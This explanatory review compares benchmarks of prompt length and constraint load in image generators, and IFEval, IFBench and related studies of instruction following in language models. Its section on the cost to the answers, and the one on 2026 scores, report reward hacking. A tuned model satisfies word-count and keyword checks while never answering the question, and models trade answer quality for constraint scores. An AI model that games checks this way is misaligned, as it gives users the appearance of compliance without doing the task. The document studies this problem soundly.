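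In the six main categories, short prompts average 10 to 15 words and long ones 52 to 67. Both versions of a prompt use the same checklist of yes-or-no questions, so the number of scored requirements stays the same. The judge, a version of Qwen3-VL that Wei and colleagues trained for the purpose, matched human answers on 91% of 560 test questions. The overall score also includes separate measures of style and of text in the picture. This table gives overall scores, in per cent, for 14 of the 25 models.

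| Model | Short | Long | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 93.1 | 93.3 | +0.2 |
| Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | 89.2 | 88.5 | −0.7 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 87.2 | 87.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.0 | 87.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 86.1 | 87.6 | +1.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 72.6 | 71.0 | −1.6 |
| DALL·E 3 | 72.2 | 70.2 | −2.0 |
| Bagel | 71.0 | 71.3 | +0.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.5 | 68.5 | −1.0 |
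| Midjourney v7 | 67.7 | 62.7 | −5.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 66.5 | 67.0 | +0.5 |
| SANA Sprint | 64.4 | 57.9 | −6.5 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 50.4 | 54.6 | +4.2 |
| PixArt-α | 45.9 | 49.6 | +3.7 |

Scores were an average of 0.7 points lower on the long versions across all 25 models. Ten models did better and fifteen did worse, but the difference was 2 points or less for twenty of the 25. Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models cope well with changes in length and weak ones don't. The scores support the claim about strong models, since none of the seven models above 85% on short prompts changed by more than 1.5 points. Weaker models' scores changed more, but some rose and others fell, so length was not consistently bad for them.

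A small change in the overall score can hide larger changes that cancel out. FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 88.8% to 81.5% on relations between objects, but rose from 68.2% to 74.4% on prompts that combined relations with attributes such as colour.

Scores depended much more on what a prompt asked for than on its length. TIIF-Bench has one category for relations, one for what Wei and colleagues call reasoning (counts, comparisons, negation and telling similar things apart), and one that combines the two. The scores here are averages over the 25 models.

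| Category | Words, short → long | Questions per prompt | Score, short | Score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 10 → 52 | 3.9 | 82.6% | 81.7% |
| Reasoning | 14 → 64 | 4.1 | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Relation and reasoning | 15 → 62 | 5.0 | 67.7% | 68.1% |

Making the prompts four or five times as long changed each average score by less than a point, while combining the two kinds of content lowered it by 8 to 15 points. All 25 models did better on relation prompts of about 52 words than on combined prompts of about 15 words. Scores are per requirement, so the requirements in the combined prompts must have been harder to meet.

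The number of requirements may not explain why the prompts were harder, because the kinds of requirement also changed. The relation category includes actions, such as a dragon perching on a mountain, while the combined category uses only positions.

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) has 8,000 prompts in eight categories. People rated a sample of pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt, and dividing by 5 gives a score between 0.2 and 1. Stable Diffusion 2 averaged 0.98 for actions and other interactions between objects, but 0.35 for positions such as "a girl on the left of a horse". It averaged 0.85 in the complex category, which has prompts such as "a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains". The chair prompt is longer than the horse prompt and has about twice as many requirements, but its category was far easier. Partial credit explains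 some of the difference, since one mistake in seven requirements lowers the score less than one in three.

### Imag-Eval

*Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate prompt length from content. It has 1,140 prompts with 8,842 rules about the number, colour, size and position of objects, people's emotions, and the wording of signs. A program chose the rules, and GPT-5 turned them into descriptions. One prompt describes a street with a yellow parking meter, a large pink bear, a surprised person, and a sign that reads "Pink Bear Ahead".

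The benchmark measures the demands of each prompt by its compositional load:

CL = I + E + T + C + S + P

I is the number of individual objects, E the number of emotions and T the number of pieces of text. C, S and P are the numbers of colour, size and position constraints, with each constraint counted once for each object it applies to. "Three blue cups" has a load of 6, three for the cups and three for their colours, and "five blue cups" has a load of 10. GenEval 2 would count three requirements in each prompt.

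Six models generated more than 5,500 images, and 14 annotators checked them, with three assigned to each model's set. The annotators judged emotion and object completeness by majority vote. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque also tried automatic judges, but these rarely agreed with people on completeness more than 70% of the time.

Easy prompts ask for up to two of each object, medium prompts for up to three and hard prompts for up to five. On prompts that tested every skill at once, counting accuracy fell by 71% from easy to hard, while colour accuracy fell by only 19%. However, the average length in the whole benchmark also grew from 69 tokens to 109, so this comparison has the same problem as DPG-Bench. (A token here is roughly a word or punctuation mark.)

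### Prompts of 50 to 77 tokens

To hold prompt length steady, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque chose the range where the three levels overlapped most, 50 to 77 tokens. This range contains about 100 prompts per level.

| Average per prompt | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 65.4 | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| Nouns | 18.4 | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| Connecting words, such as "with" or "under" | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

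Accuracy on most skills still fell from easy to hard. Since the prompts were about equally long, length can't explain the fall.

But the number of requirements may not explain it either. Hard prompts in this range contain about as many nouns and connecting words as easy ones, so they probably have a similar number of requirements. They probably differ mainly in asking for four or five of an object instead of one or two. Changing "two" to "five" adds no words or requirements, but it makes the counting requirement harder and gives the model more objects to colour and place.

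Prompts of the same difficulty level provide better evidence on the number of requirements. Even among easy prompts, accuracy usually fell as the number of skills tested together rose from two to six. But prompt length was not held constant, so it may also have increased.

### The regression

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque put all the variables on a common scale and fitted a regression for each skill to estimate the effects of length and load together. A coefficient of −0.36 for load means that when load rises by one standard deviation and length stays the same, accuracy falls by 0.36 standard deviations.

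| Outcome | Length | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Counting accuracy | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Position accuracy | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| Size accuracy | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| Colour accuracy | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Error rate in written text | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Emotion accuracy | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Object completeness | +0.07 | +0.02 |

In the first four rows, load has a clear effect, but the study detected no effect of length. For counting, the 95% confidence interval is −0.44 to −0.27 for load and −0.06 to +0.10 for length, so any harm from length must be small.

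Emotion showed the opposite pattern, since it was less accurate on longer prompts and load made no detectable difference. Object completeness, which a picture fails if it contains an extra arm or a floating object, was slightly better on longer prompts and also unrelated to load. Both skills require more interpretation than counting does. Written text is a partial exception, because longer prompts and higher load were each associated with more errors.

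Length and load are strongly correlated in this dataset. The study reports variance inflation factors of 2.8 to 3.5. These factors measure how much correlation between predictors reduces a regression's precision, and with two predictors, these values imply a correlation of 0.80 to 0.85. The estimates therefore rely on the minority of prompts that are long with a low load or short with a high one. The confidence interval for counting is still narrow enough to separate the two effects, but it may be too narrow because it was calculated as if the results were independent, even though several models drew the same prompts.

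Because length and load are correlated, length can also look harmful when it isn't. The coefficients for counting imply a correlation of about −0.29 between length and accuracy when load is ignored, but the regression attributes nearly all of that decline to load. Length and load together explain only about 12% of the variation in counting accuracy, so most of the difference between pictures comes from other things, such as which model drew them.

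A more serious problem is that load includes the number of individual objects, and five apples are harder to count out correctly than two. Part of the −0.36 must therefore reflect larger numbers rather than more requirements. The effects on position, size and colour are better evidence that requirements interfere with one another, but they are at most about half as large. A regression with separate terms for the number of objects and the number of rules would show how much each contributes.

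Each model generated one image per prompt, and the models that ran locally all used the same random seed. This adds noise, especially with only 100 prompts per level, but it doesn't obviously bias the comparison between prompt length and number of requirements.

The annotators could also see which model had made each picture and whether the prompt was "easy", "medium" or "hard", because the file name included both. A bias for or against a model would mostly affect the ranking of models, not the comparison between long and short prompts. But an annotator who expected hard prompts to fail might have judged them more strictly, which would exaggerate the effect of load. This is less likely for counts than for emotions, and the effect of load was largest for counts.

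### Extra content in the long prompts

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque also re-examined more than 2,000 TIIF-Bench prompts. In one pair, the short version puts a cup to the left of a pig, while the long version also describes the cup as "a simple vessel of ceramic or maybe porcelain" and adds a quiet, still atmosphere. The researchers treated recurring additions of this kind as rules and found that the long version had more content in over 90% of the pairs they analysed. The instruction to GPT-4o had ruled out new objects, but not new materials or moods.

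TIIF-Bench therefore tests more than prompt length. But the shared checklist doesn't cover the added details, so they could lower a score only by distracting the model from the original requirements. The average score fell by 0.7 points, so neither the extra words nor the unscored details lowered scores much overall.

This result also limits what load can explain, because the long versions should have scored clearly lower if every detail in a prompt added equally to the load. Perhaps a loose description of a cup is easier to follow than an exact count or position. The details might also have helped with some requirements and hurt others, as the mixed results for FLUX.1-dev suggest.

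### Rewriting prompts

Longer prompts can improve instruction following, as they did on GenEval. Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the GenEval 2 prompts in more detail, up to 110 words, and tested six models on both versions. People judged every picture against the original short prompt. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Per requirement, original | Per requirement, rewritten | Whole prompt, original | Whole prompt, rewritten |
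|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 64.5 | 69.3 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

Rewriting almost doubled FLUX.1-dev's whole-prompt score and removed about 40% of its errors on single requirements. With 400 pictures per version, the 14-point gain in whole-prompt score is nearly five standard errors if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The gains for Gemini and Stable Diffusion 3 medium are small enough to be due to chance.

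In TIIF-Bench, by contrast, the long versions lowered FLUX.1-dev's overall score by 1.6 points. The style of rewriting may be the reason. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4o for complex structure and rhetorical flourishes, so the long version of the cup prompt is a single winding sentence in which the pig "stands as a silent and innocent observer". Kamath and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples written in plain, concrete sentences. One example expands a request for a green bus and a purple microwave into several sentences about the bus, on the left, followed by several about the microwave, on the right. This rewrite specifies where each object goes and keeps its colour next to its name. Nobody has tested both styles on the same prompts with the same judge, so other differences between the benchmarks could also contribute.

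If one developer reports a score with rewritten prompts and another with the original prompts, the difference may come from GPT-4o's rewriting rather than from the image models. On GenEval 2, FLUX.1-dev with rewriting scores slightly above Qwen-Image without it, although Qwen-Image scores 6 points higher when both use rewritten prompts and 11 points higher when neither does.

The benefit probably also depends on how a model was trained. Hu and colleagues found that captions in the LAION training dataset average just under 10 words. Kamath and colleagues did not test rewriting on Stable Diffusion 2.1 or SDXL because neither model was trained for it. Their results don't show that longer prompts help older models.

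### The 77-token limit

Length itself can do harm when a prompt exceeds the text encoder's limit. The encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing, and many image models use the text half of CLIP for this. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the software usually drops the rest. If "behind five metal croissants" comes after the cut, the model can draw the croissants only by luck, so the whole-prompt score on that prompt is close to zero, however capable the model is.

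DPG-Bench prompts average 67 words and 84 CLIP tokens, or about 1.25 tokens per word. CLIP's limit is 77 tokens, or about 62 words at that rate. The average prompt therefore loses its last 7 tokens, about 8% of its length, so truncation probably explains little of early models' low scores on DPG-Bench. A 110-word prompt would lose more than 40%.

When a prompt is too long for a model, the order of the words determines what is lost. Stable Diffusion 3 medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 large and FLUX.1-dev all use CLIP, and their scores rose even though many of the rewritten GenEval 2 prompts exceeded CLIP's limit. Kamath and colleagues note that the missing endings mostly described the style of the picture, not its objects or their positions. The three models also use T5, a second encoder that can read longer prompts, so they may not have lost the endings entirely.

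ELLA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced alongside DPG-Bench, connects a language model to an existing image model in place of CLIP. In one experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing CLIP with T5 raised the DPG-Bench score from 63.2% to 71.7%. It also raised the colour score from 0.38 to 0.56 on short prompts from an earlier version of T2I-CompBench++. Those prompts average about 13 CLIP tokens, so truncation can't have affected them. Hu and colleagues had also trained the connection on millions of pictures with long captions. The improvement therefore reflects a better encoder and better training data, and doesn't measure how much truncation lowers scores.

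The clearest signs of harm come from the TIIF-Bench prompts that ask for text in the picture. Their short versions average 25 words and their long versions 191. This table gives the percentage of requested words that appeared correctly.

| Model | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 57.2 | 24.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 67.7 | 46.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 53.5 | 58.7 |
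| DALL·E 3 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 84.6 | 82.2 |

SDXL relies entirely on CLIP, which would process only about the first third of a 191-word prompt. If the requested words were equally likely to appear anywhere in the prompt, SDXL should have kept about a third of its score, or 4%. It scored 1%, so the words may tend to come late in the prompt, or the long description may lower the score in some other way.

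Wei and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 have trouble picking out the requested text from the surrounding description. FLUX.1-dev and DALL·E 3 did better on the long versions of the prompts, so this isn't a general weakness of image models. Moving the requested words to the start of each long prompt would test whether truncation causes the low scores instead. The scores should recover if it does, but stay low if the surrounding description is the cause.

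Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque used a tool that lets models accept prompts beyond their usual limit. Their finding that prompt length has little effect on counting, position, size and colour therefore applies to models that receive the whole prompt, and it may not hold for SDXL with its standard settings.

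## Language models on familiar and unfamiliar constraints

GenEval and GenEval 2 differ in several ways that could explain why a gain shrank from one to the other. Comparing IFEval and IFBench, two benchmarks for language models, comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar requirements. Both add a few constraints to a request and check them with a program, but IFBench uses new types of constraint. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scores 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

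### IFEval

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval in 2023 because human raters are slow and expensive and model judges can be biased. They chose 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas, using exactly N bullet points, or ending with a given phrase. They made the 541 prompts by adding one to three random constraints to each simple request. A language model then identified illogical combinations for removal and reworded the rest, and the researchers edited every prompt by hand.

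A program that checks answers can fail a good one on a technicality. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, it checks eight versions of each answer, which are the original and every version made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The answer passes if any version meets the constraint. Loose scoring can also pass wrong answers, since removing a line may bring a text under its word limit.

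In November 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring. By 2025, GPT-5 reached 95.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

### IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench in 2025 to test whether such scores extend to constraints outside IFEval's list. They asked users for constraints they had tried, wrote others themselves, and kept 58 types that a program could check. Most of the 300 prompts add these constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

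| Skill | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Use a word N times | Make a keyword the mth word of the nth sentence |
| Length | Write at least N sentences | Make each sentence exactly N words longer than the last |
| Format | Use exactly N bullet points | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Letters | Write only in capitals | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Copying | Repeat the request, then answer it | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |

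The number of constraints per prompt can't explain why IFBench is harder than IFEval. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 IFBench prompts have one constraint and 44 have two, while IFEval prompts have up to three. After its DPO stage, Tülu 3 passed 81.1% of IFEval prompts. If it had met 81% of IFBench's constraints, it would have passed about 79% of the prompts under the p^k rule. It passed 25.5%, so the new constraints must be harder, less familiar, or both.

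### How Tülu 3 was tuned

Most developers keep their tuning data private, but Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published theirs along with the model's scores after each stage. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta without any tuning for conversation, and tuned it in three stages:

1. In supervised tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers to about 939,000 prompts. For 29,980 of these, GPT-4o had written new requests using IFEval's 25 types of constraint.
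2. DPO used about 271,000 pairs of answers. For most pairs, GPT-4o chose the better answer by rating helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Nearly a third of the pairs came from two sets built around IFEval's types.
3. The final stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers. Half were mathematics problems and half were requests with IFEval's types of constraint.

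IFEval's constraints were familiar to Tülu 3 because it was trained on them at every stage. Lambert and colleagues removed the test prompts themselves from the training data, but they also used IFEval scores to choose between versions of the model.

They kept a second test, IFEval-OOD, out of these decisions. It is a forerunner of IFBench with 52 new types of constraint, several of which reappear in IFBench. The table gives whole-prompt scores on all three tests.

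| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 23.9% |
| Final stage | 82.4% | 28.9% | 24.3% |

In the final stage, the score rose by 3.4 points on IFBench and 1.3 on IFEval. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a 3.4-point gain is less than one standard error if the two runs count as independent samples. The score on IFEval-OOD rose by 0.4 points, so this stage probably did little for unfamiliar constraints.

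### Comparing the gains from DPO

The gains from DPO are larger, but the three measures disagree about which test shows more improvement.

| Measure | IFEval, 72.8% → 81.1% | IFBench, 20.7% → 25.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Relative increase | 11% | 23% |
| Share of errors removed | 31% | 6% |

The gain in points describes what a user would notice. After DPO, about eight more out of every 100 requests like those in IFEval would succeed, and about five more out of every 100 like those in IFBench. The gain in points doesn't show how much of the underlying skill carried over, because the starting scores differ.

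DPO removed almost a third of the failures on familiar constraints but only 6% of those on unfamiliar ones. The second figure, or simply the final score of 25.5% on unfamiliar constraints, is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust the model with new kinds of constraint.

Successes on IFBench became 23% more common with DPO, but they had been rare, so this relative increase doesn't show that DPO helped the model twice as much with unfamiliar constraints as with familiar ones.

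A fourth measure, the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate), favours neither low nor high starting scores. DPO multiplied the odds by 1.60 on IFEval and by 1.31 on IFBench, so the improvement seems to have partly carried over. But the 95% confidence interval for the IFBench figure runs from about 0.9 to 1.9, which includes both no improvement and one as large as IFEval's. The 6.3-point rise on IFEval-OOD makes a real improvement more likely, though IFEval-OOD shares some constraints with IFBench, so the two results aren't fully separate evidence.

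### Unfamiliarity and difficulty

A low score on IFBench doesn't prove that a model has overfitted to IFEval, that is, learned IFEval's particular constraints instead of a general skill. Some of IFBench's constraints would be hard for anyone. One requires ten palindromes of at least five letters each, and another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

An experiment by Lambert and colleagues gives better evidence of overfitting, because it changes the training data and keeps the tests the same. They repeated supervised tuning without the synthetic data that included the 29,980 IFEval-style requests. Removing this data lowered the score on IFEval's familiar constraints from 72.8% to 53.6%, but the score on IFEval-OOD's unfamiliar constraints barely changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%.

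The difficulty of IFEval-OOD can't explain this. On IFEval, the synthetic data multiplied the odds of success by 2.3. The same effect on IFEval-OOD would have raised the score from 18% to about 34%, an increase the test could easily have detected. The data also included mathematics and programming problems, but these probably didn't teach the model much about word limits or commas.

Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They trained models on 29 new types of constraint plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. Scores on IFEval were highest when training included all 25, but scores on IFBench changed much less.

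Unfamiliar numbers can lower scores too. In another experiment, models trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, were tested on a version of IFEval with a different range, such as 1 to 20. They did worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

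New wording, by contrast, hardly affects strong models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a constraint that the program doesn't check, and three change a detail such as the word limit. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them.

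That fall comes mostly from requiring the model to pass all ten versions of a prompt. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently at its original rate, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. When GPT-5 passed an original prompt, it also passed a rephrased version about 97% of the time, compared with 82% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. GPT-5's high score on IFEval therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompts, though all the variants use IFEval's types of constraint.

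### DPO and GRPO on the same data

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. For DPO, they collected answers from five language models and paired answers that met every constraint with answers that failed at least one. For GRPO, they used the checking programs to compute the reward. They ran both methods on two versions of Tülu 3, one saved after supervised tuning and one after DPO. The table gives strict scores.

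| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| Supervised | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| Supervised, then DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Supervised, then DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

For the model already trained with DPO, GRPO scores 10.0 points higher than DPO on IFEval and 1.3 points higher on IFBench. This time the gap is also larger on IFEval by the other measures. GRPO's score is 13% higher than DPO's on IFEval and 4% higher on IFBench, and it fails 49% less often on IFEval and 2% less often on IFBench.

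GRPO's lead is more than four standard errors on IFEval but about a third of one on IFBench. The IFBench scores therefore provide no good evidence that GRPO is better at teaching models to follow new types of constraints. A developer who saw only the IFEval scores would miss this and conclude that GRPO is much better at teaching models to follow constraints. With the other starting model, GRPO leads by 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench, and the IFBench difference is again within sampling error.

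The training prompts may have limited both methods. Each prompt had up to five constraints, and the five models met all of them only 6% to 26% of the time. DPO needs a fully correct answer to prefer, so it couldn't use prompts for which no model met every constraint. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five.

### Reward tuning on checkable constraints

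In their main experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO without this restriction. They took requests from Tülu 3's supervised tuning data and added constraints from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, 29 new types they wrote for training. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program checked every constraint separately. An answer's reward was the sum of its rewards for each constraint, so an answer could earn partial credit.

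Starting from Tülu 3 after DPO, this raised the IFEval score to 92.2% and the IFBench score to 44.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9% for IFBench, a figure that its tables report for a different model.)

| Measure | IFEval, 81.1% → 92.2% | IFBench, 25.5% → 44.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Relative increase | 14% | 75% |
| Share of errors removed | 59% | 26% |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 2.8 | 2.4 |

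Most of this improvement seems to have carried over. The odds of success rose by similar factors on the two tests, and the difference is well within sampling error. The gain in points on IFEval understates the improvement because the model had less room to improve there.

Some types of constraint improved much more than others.

| Benchmark | Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Letter case | 82.9% | 92.0% |
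| IFEval | Format | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| IFEval | Keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFEval | Length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench | Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench | Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench | Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench | Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

Some of IFBench's constraints were familiar to this model. IFTrain and IFBench both include the instruction to make a keyword the mth word of the nth sentence. Several other pairs are similar. For example, IFTrain requires one palindrome and IFBench requires ten. Both also require the model to copy a passage, which IFTrain marks by character positions and IFBench by word positions. At least six of the 58 test types have such a counterpart in IFTrain, and three of them are in the words category, which improved the most.

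The 29-point rise in the format category's score is better evidence of a general skill, because IFTrain's format constraints, such as putting every word in square brackets, are quite different from IFBench's emoji, nested quotations and title case. Leaving the near-duplicates out of the score would show how much of the 19-point gain depends on them.

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of constraints per training prompt. Training on up to five or six at once gave better results on both benchmarks than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. They don't establish why, but one possible reason is that adding constraints leaves fewer prompts on which every answer earns the same reward, which provide no learning signal for GRPO. If a model meets each constraint 92% of the time, all 16 answers will be correct about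 a quarter of the time for a prompt with one constraint, but almost never for a prompt with six.

The training method with the higher IFEval score can also be the one that does worse on unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues applied reward tuning directly to Llama 3.1 8B, the untuned model that Tülu 3 was built from, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The resulting model scored 88.2% on IFEval, 4 points below the tuned version of Tülu 3, but 54.1% on IFBench, almost 10 points above it. The reasoning may have helped with unfamiliar constraints, since it lets a model plan and count before it answers. But the two runs also started from different models and had different length limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

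### The cost to the answers

A checking program doesn't test whether a response answers the question. One training prompt described a flower shop that sells more pots when it lowers its price, and asked which price cut would bring the highest profit. It also set four constraints:

- use the word "interview" at least five times
- write at least 972 words
- include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
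- highlight at least six sections

A model tuned on these rewards kept repeating the required words in bold and never worked out the price. A long enough response of this kind can satisfy all four checks.

This is an extreme case, but the answers also got worse on average. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the original requests, ignoring the constraints. It rated the model's responses lower after reward tuning than before on both IFEval and IFBench. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, undoing more than half of the rise from DPO. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about 2 points.

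The researchers tried to fix this by adding a second reward from a preference model. An answer that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if this model rated it above 7, roughly the average rating, and lost 0.5 points otherwise. An answer that met no constraints got no bonus, whatever its rating.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
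| Reward from constraints only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Reward from constraints and preferences | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The combined reward preserved most of the chat quality, but it kept 45% of the original gain on familiar constraints and only about a quarter of the gain on unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model as scoring slightly lower on instruction following, which fits the 6-point difference on IFEval but understates the difference of nearly 15 points on IFBench. The model may have improved less partly because it trained for only 1,100 steps, while the researchers' runs typically took about 2,000.

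### IFBench scores in 2026

When IFBench came out in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. By mid-2026, the best had passed 80%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking, lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The test has 300 prompts, so first and second place differ by about one prompt.

These scores show that most of IFBench's constraints are achievable, so the low scores of 2025 reflected the models' limits more than impossible constraints. However, the scores don't show whether models have become better at unfamiliar constraints in general, because IFBench's are no longer unfamiliar. Pyatkin and colleagues published all 58 types and their checking programs, along with IFTrain, so developers could train on the same types or close imitations, as they had with IFEval. For example, Nvidia's report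 on Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

Reasoning before answering should help models follow constraints they have never practised, because they can draft a sentence, count its words and correct it. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues' reward-tuned models outscored most leading models on IFBench, but not OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Models may also achieve high constraint scores by giving worse answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026) compared leading models on constraint satisfaction and response quality. Every model answered well without constraints. Adding constraints lowered answer quality, with the largest declines among the models that satisfied the most constraints. Models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions tended to fit this pattern. Artificial Analysis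 and several developers report only the constraint score, which doesn't measure answer quality.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, though. One IFBench constraint forbids spaces, and another requires a new line for every word. Following either makes a response unpleasant to read, so a model can give a much better answer by ignoring the constraint. Lower quality is evidence of reward hacking only if a better answer could have met the same constraint. Comparing models only on responses that satisfy the constraints would make it easier to distinguish reward hacking from the unavoidable loss of quality.

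The best test of general skill would be another set of constraints that developers haven't seen. Newer benchmarks cover kinds of constraint that IFBench leaves out. *LIFT* (October 2026) introduces constraints on an answer's content and constraints that apply to only part of the answer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (September 2026) describes a private test of 1,000 prompts drawn from a company's real requests. Many of its constraints specify the fields of a data file and the values each field may contain, and these matter more to a business than constraints such as writing palindromes. Keeping the test private prevents other developers from training on its prompts, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking its results.

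## Adding constraints one at a time in language models

Most IFBench prompts contain a single constraint, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models follow prompts with eight. To measure how the number of constraints affects performance, researchers keep the task and the pool of constraint types fixed and add constraints one at a time.

Jiang and colleagues brought this design to language models in 2023 with FollowBench, which adds one constraint per level, up to five. It reports a whole-prompt score, a per-requirement score, and the level a model can sustain. GPT-4 judges the constraints that a program can't check. Harada and colleagues point out that FollowBench has only 17 prompts per level in the part that mixes constraint types. With so few prompts, a score of 50% has a standard error of 12 points, and models sometimes score higher with more constraints than with fewer.

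### ManyIFEval

Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval to avoid these problems. They took 216 tasks, including the sleep post, and 15 constraint types from IFEval. They wrote ten versions of each task, with one to ten compatible instructions, and used IFEval's programs to check the answers. These are the 2025 results for eight of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Per instruction, one given | Per instruction, ten given | Whole prompt, five given | Whole prompt, ten given |
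|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100 | 98 | 90 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 72 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 92 | 71 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 92 | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 57 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 63 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 40 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 55 | 8 | 0 |

Six of these models score between 94% and 96% with one instruction but between 2% and 48% with ten. IFEval also hides these differences, as DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B score within 2 points of each other on that benchmark.

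Per-instruction accuracy stays fairly steady only for the strongest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both follow 95% of single instructions, so the p^k rule predicts that each would satisfy 60% of ten-instruction prompts. Claude scores 12 points below that prediction, and Qwen scores 58 points below it. Most of Claude's decline therefore comes from having more instructions to follow, while most of Qwen's comes from following each one less reliably.

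A lenient judge can hide much of the decline. When the checking programs score the responses, GPT-4o's whole-prompt score falls from 57% with five instructions to 21% with ten, a drop of 36 points. When GPT-4o is the judge, the score falls from 82% to 66%, a drop of 16 points.

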